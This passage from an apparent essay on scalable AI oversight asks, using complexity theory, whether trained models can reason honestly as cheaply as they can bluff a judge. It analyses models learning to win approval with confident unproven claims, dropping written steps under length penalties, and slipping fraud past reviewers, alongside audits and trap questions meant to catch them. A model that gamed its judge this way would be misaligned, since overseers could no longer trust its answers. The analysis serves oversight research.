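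A little search may help detect errors in a model's quick judgments. In one of the games that Ruoss and colleagues analyzed, their network strongly favored capturing a knight with a rook and rated its own position as better, while Stockfish disagreed. On the next move, the network's evaluation agreed with Stockfish's. A model that looked one step past its answer and compared the two judgments would have had a warning, for roughly the compute of a second quick judgment. This check cannot detect an error that persists from one step to the next.

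### Under a speed penalty

Of these replies, breaking questions into familiar steps is the strongest when training penalizes computation. In the insulin pump example, the 2,500-token answer fits within the earlier budget of 4,000 tokens, but the 12,000-token answer does not. Under the earlier length penalty of 0.00001 per token, a bluff scores higher than the 12,000-token answer if the judge approves it more than 88.1 percent of the time. To score higher than the 2,500-token answer, the bluff needs approval more than 97.6 percent of the time. A speed prior penalizes computation more heavily. It gives the honest program about 1/31 of the weight of an equally long dishonest program when the answer takes 2,500 tokens, compared with 1/150 when it takes 12,000.

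The penalty could also train a model to skip the written steps. Writing down one intermediate fact might take 20 tokens, which lowers the reward by 0.0002. With a reliable answer key, raising accuracy from 60 to 95 percent far outweighs that loss. But if a judge approves wrong combinations as readily as right ones, the extra accuracy earns no reward, and the small penalty is enough to remove the step.

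The developer can still train on new questions later if it produces the slow answers separately, with no penalty, and applies the penalty only to the fast model that learns from them. Until then, this training offers no protection. A model may be able to bluff without the same delay, since tricks that work on a fixed judge might also work on a new subject immediately.

Of the three, slowing down is the most vulnerable to efforts to save computation. A limit of 4,000 tokens on every answer rules it out, even though the average answer takes only 1,450. A budget shared across many questions would allow it, so a developer who needs to save computation can do less damage by limiting total tokens instead. A length penalty also allows slow answers, but only where they earn enough extra reward. An answer that takes 10,100 tokens earns about 0.90 if the judge always approves it, so slowing down is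 worthwhile only when the judge would reject the fast answer at least one time in ten. The judge may be least able to tell good answers from bad ones on a new kind of question. If so, training could teach the model to stop slowing down on the questions where its intuition is worst.

The embezzler made the rounding code look familiar, so the model has no reason to slow down. Random audits don't require the model to be suspicious. If one program in a hundred gets a full review, an embezzler who has to get 200 altered programs past the reviewer has an 87 percent chance of facing at least one full review. These reviews help only if slow reasoning can find what intuition missed.

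## Computations that stay expensive however long one trains

A full review catches the embezzler only if slow reasoning can find the fraud. More examples can help with questions that are hard because they are unfamiliar, but some questions are hard for other reasons. A model may have practiced on a million questions of exactly the same kind and still need as much computation for the next one as for the first. Complexity theory, which studies how much computation problems require, offers a way to describe such questions.

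### Weights as advice

Complexity theorists describe preparation as advice, a string of bits that a program receives along with its input. Preparing the advice may take unlimited computation, but it must be finished before the input arrives, so the advice can depend on the input's length but not on its content. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) gives the standard definition of P/poly, the class of problems that a program can solve in polynomial time with advice of polynomial size. "Polynomial" means growing no faster than some fixed power of the input length $n$, such as $n^3$, whereas $2^n$ eventually exceeds every such power.

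A trained model's weights fit this description well, because the developer prepares them once and the model then has limited time for each question. The comparison favors training, since it ignores how much computation the preparation takes and whether gradient descent would find the right weights. So if no advice of reasonable size makes a problem quick to solve, no training run will either.

In the 1990s, Cadoli, Donini, Liberatore and Schaerf, working in a field called knowledge compilation, studied which problems preparation can help with. They split each question into a part that stays fixed, such as a rulebook, and a part that varies, such as a case. A problem is compilable if the fixed part can be turned into a data structure of polynomial size that lets a program answer every case in polynomial time. This definition is close to a mathematical version of the amortization argument's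 first premise, that honest computation can be compiled.

Compilation always works when there are few possible cases. Suppose an employment contract has 100 yes-or-no features, and people ask only whether the company's rulebook requires a given feature or rules it out. There are 200 such questions, so a table with 200 entries covers them all, however long each entry took to work out.

Compiling a rulebook in advance probably fails when a question can combine the rules freely. Suppose contracts have 100 yes-or-no features, and the rulebook lists all of the roughly 1.3 million possible clauses about three of them, such as "the job is part-time, or it carries a pension, or it is not seasonal." A customer selects some of these clauses and asks whether any contract can satisfy them all. Every clause is familiar and the rulebook never changes, but the possible selections include every instance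 of 3-SAT with 100 variables. If someone could compile such rulebooks for any number of features, the compiled rulebooks would be advice for solving 3-SAT.

### What would follow if such advice existed

3-SAT belongs to NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. It is one of the hardest in that class, since a program can quickly translate any other NP problem into it. Lance Fortnow's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) gives another example, finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. If someone names such a group, a judge can confirm it by checking 44,850 pairs. Nobody knows how to find one much faster than by trying every group of 300.

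If every NP problem had a fast algorithm, P would equal NP. Advice might conceivably help even if no such algorithm exists. In 1980, Richard Karp and Richard Lipton proved that if it did, there would be a surprising consequence for the polynomial hierarchy, a series of problem classes that starts with NP. An NP question is whether there is a solution that passes a quick check. A question one level up might be whether there is a plan that passes a quick check for every objection. Each further level adds another "there is" or "for every." Lechner and colleagues point out that research on overseeing AI generally assumes that the true answer lies in this hierarchy, where a debate with enough moves can establish it.

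According to the Karp-Lipton theorem, if circuits of polynomial size could solve every NP problem, the whole hierarchy would collapse to its second level. (Having circuits of polynomial size, one for each input length, is equivalent to having advice of polynomial size.) The main steps are these:

1. Take a question of the form "For every challenge, is there a reply that passes a quick check?"
2. Suppose that small circuits solve NP problems. They can then also find a reply, one bit at a time. We ask whether a good reply starts with 0, choose 1 if not, and continue with the next bit.
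3. The original question is now equivalent to "Is there a circuit that, for every challenge, produces a reply that passes the check?" Nobody has to trust the circuit, because the check tests each reply.
4. "For every, there is" has become "there is, for every." Repeating this swap in longer questions lets neighboring phrases of the same kind merge, until only two are left.

If polynomial-size circuits could solve 3-SAT, any debate with a fixed number of moves could be shortened to one claim and one objection, followed by a quick check. Most theorists find this implausible, so they expect that no such circuits exist. If they are right, no weights of polynomial size can answer every 3-SAT question quickly and correctly, whatever method produces them. This argument doesn't rule out weights that answer most questions correctly.

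### Too few steps in a single pass

A different limit applies even to problems that an ordinary program solves quickly. Merrill and Sabharwal studied transformers, the type of network behind most language models, when they answer in a single pass. They proved that if the precision of a transformer's internal numbers grows only with the logarithm of the input length, a threshold circuit of constant depth can compute whatever the transformer computes. Each gate in such a circuit compares the number of its inputs that are on with a fixed number. The circuit's depth, which is the number of gates on its longest path, depends on how many layers the transformer has and not on how long the question is. A longer question, like filler in a prompt, therefore allows more work in parallel but no more steps in sequence.

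This limit holds for all weights, so training can't remove it, whereas measurements of how far models get without written steps depend on how developers happen to train them. Putting advice in the prompt doesn't remove the limit either, because setting some of a circuit's inputs in advance doesn't make it deeper. Training can't add steps to a pass, though it can replace a sequence of steps with stored knowledge where the right knowledge exists.

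A shell game with five cups illustrates the problem. The ball starts under cup 1, and there are four shuffles:

- Shuffle A swaps positions 1 and 2.
- Shuffle B moves the cup at 2 to 3, the one at 3 to 5, and the one at 5 to 2.
- Shuffle C swaps positions 3 and 4.
- Shuffle D moves the cup at 4 to 1, the one at 1 to 5, and the one at 5 to 4.

A ball under one of five cups goes from position 1 to 2, then to 3, to 4 and back to 1. Each step needs the result of the one before. Repeating the same shuffle a thousand times would be easy to amortize, because the positions soon recur. A random list of a thousand shuffles has no such pattern, even though a model could memorize all 120 possible shuffles of five cups.

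A network can partly get around this by combining A with B and, at the same time, C with D. A followed by B takes the ball from 1 to 3, and C followed by D takes it from 3 to 1. A second round combines these two results, so four shuffles need two rounds. A thousand need 10, and a million need 20. A network with a hundred layers might therefore have enough depth for any list it could read. The example suggests only that no fixed number of layers is enough for lists of every length, and it can't show that today's models have to write out their steps.

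*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve this problem if it writes a number of steps proportional to the length of the list. It also proved that such a transformer can't solve the problem in one pass if TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹, as is widely conjectured. TC⁰ contains the problems that constant-depth threshold circuits can solve, and NC¹ contains those that ordinary circuits can solve when their depth may grow with the logarithm of the input length.

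Experiments by Li and colleagues agree with the theory. When small transformers had to compose permutations of five objects without writing out steps, they were right about 20 percent of the time in most cases, which is what guessing would give. To test whether written steps help only by giving the model more to learn from, Li and colleagues also trained some models to predict every intermediate result without letting them read those results back. These models still couldn't solve the task well, so the models needed to use each written result as input for the next step.

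The general theorem is that $T$ written steps let a transformer carry out any circuit with $T$ gates. Each token records the output of one gate, and the next pass looks up the outputs it needs, computes one more gate and writes down the result. With polynomially many steps, the model can solve exactly the problems in P/poly. But Li and colleagues proved that if the number of steps is only proportional to the logarithm of the input length, the model can still solve only problems that constant-depth circuits can solve. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) also finds that such short chains add little power, while chains as long as the input help with sequential problems. Strong pressure for brevity could therefore remove the benefit of written reasoning well before it eliminates the chain.

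Repeated squaring seems harder to speed up than the shell game. If we start with 2 and repeatedly square, each time keeping only the remainder after dividing by 35, we get 4, 16, 11, 16, 11 and so on, and the tenth result is 16. Nobody has found a way to do the squarings in parallel when the divisor is very large and its prime factors are unknown.

Anyone who knows the factors can take a shortcut. Since 35 is 5 × 7, exponents that differ by (5 − 1) × (7 − 1) = 24 give the same remainder. Ten squarings raise 2 to the power 1,024, and 1,024 leaves a remainder of 16 when divided by 24, so computing $2^{16}$ is enough, which takes four squarings. With a 617-digit divisor, this shortcut replaces a million squarings with a few thousand multiplications. Li and colleagues tested a simpler version, with prime divisors below 1,000, that doesn't fully meet the conditions of the hardness conjecture.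 The task was still difficult for their transformers without written steps, but a single layer was enough when the model wrote out the steps.

### Problems designed to resist preparation

The shortcut makes squaring fast for someone who can factor the divisor, but training probably can't make factoring fast. Solved examples are easy to make, because a developer can choose two primes and multiply them. But even if a model trained on a billion such products, the next question would almost certainly share no factor with any of them, because there are more than $10^{300}$ primes of the size used in a 617-digit product. No one knows of a pattern in the digits of a product that would let a fast network recover its factors. Widely used encryption relies on there being no such pattern, although a large enough quantum computer could factor quickly.

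Decryption shows more clearly when preparation helps. If every message uses the same secret key, an attacker who finds it once can read all later messages with little computation, so the work of finding the key is amortized over all of them. With a new random key for each message, the attacker has nothing useful to store.

Security engineers have a standard defense against amortization. Websites store passwords in scrambled form, and attackers used to prepare large tables of scrambled common passwords to reuse against every site. Sites now add a random string, called a salt, to each password before scrambling it. With a 128-bit salt, an attacker would need a separate table for each of about $3 \times 10^{38}$ possible salts.

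Slow reasoning fails in these cases too, so it produces no correct answer to distill into a fast model. The amortization argument then depends on whether the model can report its uncertainty honestly with little compute.

### Which claims are theorems

Several of these limits depend on unproved conjectures. The table gives their status in early December 2026, after an unusually eventful year for complexity theory.

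| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| If small circuits solved all NP problems, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse | Proved (Karp and Lipton) |
| Constant-depth threshold circuits can simulate one pass of a transformer with logarithmic precision | Proved (Merrill and Sabharwal) |
| $T$ written steps are enough to carry out a circuit with $T$ gates | Proved (Li and colleagues) |
| P ≠ NP | Open |
| NP problems have no polynomial-size circuits | Unproved, and stronger than P ≠ NP |
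| The polynomial hierarchy does not collapse | Unproved, and stronger still |
| No polynomial-time algorithm factors large numbers on an ordinary computer | Unproved, and would imply P ≠ NP |
| TC⁰ ≠ NC¹ | Apparently still open |
| 3-SAT takes exponential time (the Exponential Time Hypothesis) | Refuted in October 2026 |
| VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP | Proved in November 2026 |

Fortnow described P versus NP as open on December 3, so nobody had proved any of the claims that would imply P ≠ NP. The conjecture about TC⁰ and NC¹ is separate, and the best evidence on its status is indirect. Fortnow explains in *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that the November proof concerns circuits that only add and multiply, which could be much weaker than ordinary circuits, and that it provides no technique for separating the traditional classes.

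The refuted hypothesis matters because people often used it to argue that hard problems need exponential time. It held that every algorithm for 3-SAT takes at least $2^{cn}$ steps for some constant $c > 0$, where $n$ is the number of variables. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the running time of OpenAI's new algorithm, whose main factor is

$$2^{O(n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n})}.$$

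The exponent grows slightly more slowly than $n$, which is enough to refute the hypothesis. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents another refutation. Results that relied on the hypothesis may still be true, as Fortnow notes, but it no longer supports them. None of the limits described above depends on the hypothesis.

The refutation has not made 3-SAT easier in practice. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from the algorithm's settings that the algorithm tries every possibility unless the input has at least $2^{131{,}071}$ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. Still, the refutation is a reason not to treat conjectured hardness as permanent. A practical new algorithm would be amortization on a very large scale, since one discovery would reduce the computation needed for every later question.

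Experts are confident that P ≠ NP but disagree about how soon a proof might come. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) reports lowering his confidence from 97 to 95 percent after the refutation and raising it to 96 percent after the proof of VP ≠ VNP. He thinks a proof of P ≠ NP could follow soon, while Fortnow doesn't expect to see one in his lifetime. Only a fast algorithm or small circuits would let amortization escape these limits, so neither view changes the amortization argument much.

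### Worst cases and ordinary questions

Most of these results concern programs that must be right on every input, and real questions may be much easier than the hardest inputs. Computational Complexity's *AI and Intro Theory* (2025) observes that current tools can solve or closely approximate many practical instances of the hardest NP problems. Computational Complexity's *Does Programming Help You Understand Complexity?* (2026) adds that people who don't go looking for hard problems will rarely meet one they can't solve. The results also apply only to sufficiently long inputs, and Merrill and Sabharwal acknowledge that a transformer might handle shorter ones easily.

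Learning could explain much of this practical success. Lechner and colleagues consider it unlikely that any AI will solve the worst cases of the hardest NP problems. When a system such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, appears to solve such a problem, they think it has probably learned something about which cases nature produces. Customers also choose similar combinations of contract clauses again and again, so a trained model might handle nearly all of them quickly even if P ≠ NP.

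This reply is convincing for ordinary questions but weaker when someone benefits from a hard one. A dishonest debater can build an argument around the factors of a large number, and a supplier could choose contract clauses to defeat the reviewer's software. Random instances of factoring and decryption are already hard, so no one has to choose them cleverly. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow asks what else P = NP would make possible that people can't already do by other means, and treats code-breaking as the exception.

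A "yes" can also be easier to establish than a "no." A model with good intuitions can guess a contract that satisfies every selected clause and then check it in a few steps. If the guess works, the honest answer is quick and certain. If it fails, the model has learned little, because some other contract might work. For problems like 3-SAT, no one knows a general way to give a short proof that there is no solution. The bluff "I searched thoroughly, and no such contract exists," like the assurance that the payroll program has no bugs, is therefore much safer than a false claim to have found a contract.

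### Calibrated beliefs about unfinished computations

A model that can't determine the answer to a question may still be able to estimate how likely each answer is. Suppose a number ending in 9 is the product of two large random primes, and the question is whether either prime ends in 3. Large primes end in 1, 3, 7 or 9 about equally often, and the last digits of these two must be 1 and 9, 9 and 1, 3 and 3, or 7 and 7. These four pairs are about equally likely and only one contains a 3, so the probability is about 25 percent. Reaching this estimate takes almost no computation, while finding the factors might be impossible.

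*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) describes logical induction, a general theory of such beliefs. It imagines a stock market in which each mathematical statement has a share worth one dollar if the statement is true and nothing if false. The reasoner's probability for a statement is the price at which it will buy or sell that share. Roughly, the reasoner is a logical inductor if no trading strategy that runs in polynomial time and has a limit on its possible losses can make unlimited profits.

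Suppose the market keeps pricing "one of the primes ends in 3" at 35 cents for numbers that end in 9. A trader who sells one share a day makes an average of 10 cents on each, or about 100 dollars after a thousand days, and the profit keeps growing as the answers come in. A logical inductor's prices can't allow unlimited profit like this, so they must eventually move toward 25 cents. If some fast procedure could distinguish the likelier cases, a trader would exploit that too, and the prices would have to reflect it. Garrabrant and colleagues show that such a reasoner's beliefs anticipate what a slower process later proves one statement at a time, as an honest intuition about an unfinished computation should.

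The guarantee applies only in the long run. It sets no deadline for the prices to become good, and the reasoner may make many mistakes first. The method is also far too slow to use, because it has to find prices that an ever-growing collection of possible traders can't exploit. *Logical Induction* (2016) compares it with Solomonoff's theory of prediction, an ideal that no computer can carry out, rather than with efficient approximations. The paper shows that a reasoner can have well-calibrated beliefs about results it hasn't computed, but not that training will produce a fast model with such beliefs.

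For factoring, a developer could train for this directly, because whoever multiplied the primes knows the answer. Let $q$ be the probability the model states, and let $y$ be 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. With the reward

$$1 - (q - y)^2,$$

an honest 25 percent earns about 0.81 on average, while a flat "no" earns 0.75. A model can thus learn to report its uncertainty on questions it will never be able to answer, much as other models learn to abstain.

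When neither the model nor the judge can find the answer, there is no $y$ to use in the reward. An honest model can say "I can't determine this" in a few tokens, but the cost gap compares answers that earn the same reward. Suppose the judge approves 90 percent of confident claims that no contract exists and 40 percent of admissions of ignorance. If no amount of reasoning can settle the question, the honest model can't earn the higher approval rate, so the cost gap at that level of reward is infinite and amortization can't reduce it.

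The developer would have to change what the judge rewards. The judge could give no credit for a confident "no" without a proof, but this would also penalize a model whose unproven answers are usually right. The developer could also set traps like Bob's in the factoring debate, using questions to which the developer secretly knows the answer. With contract clauses, the developer can start from a contract, select only clauses that the contract satisfies, and penalize a model that answers that no contract satisfies them all. Here too, the trap works only if the model can't recognize it.
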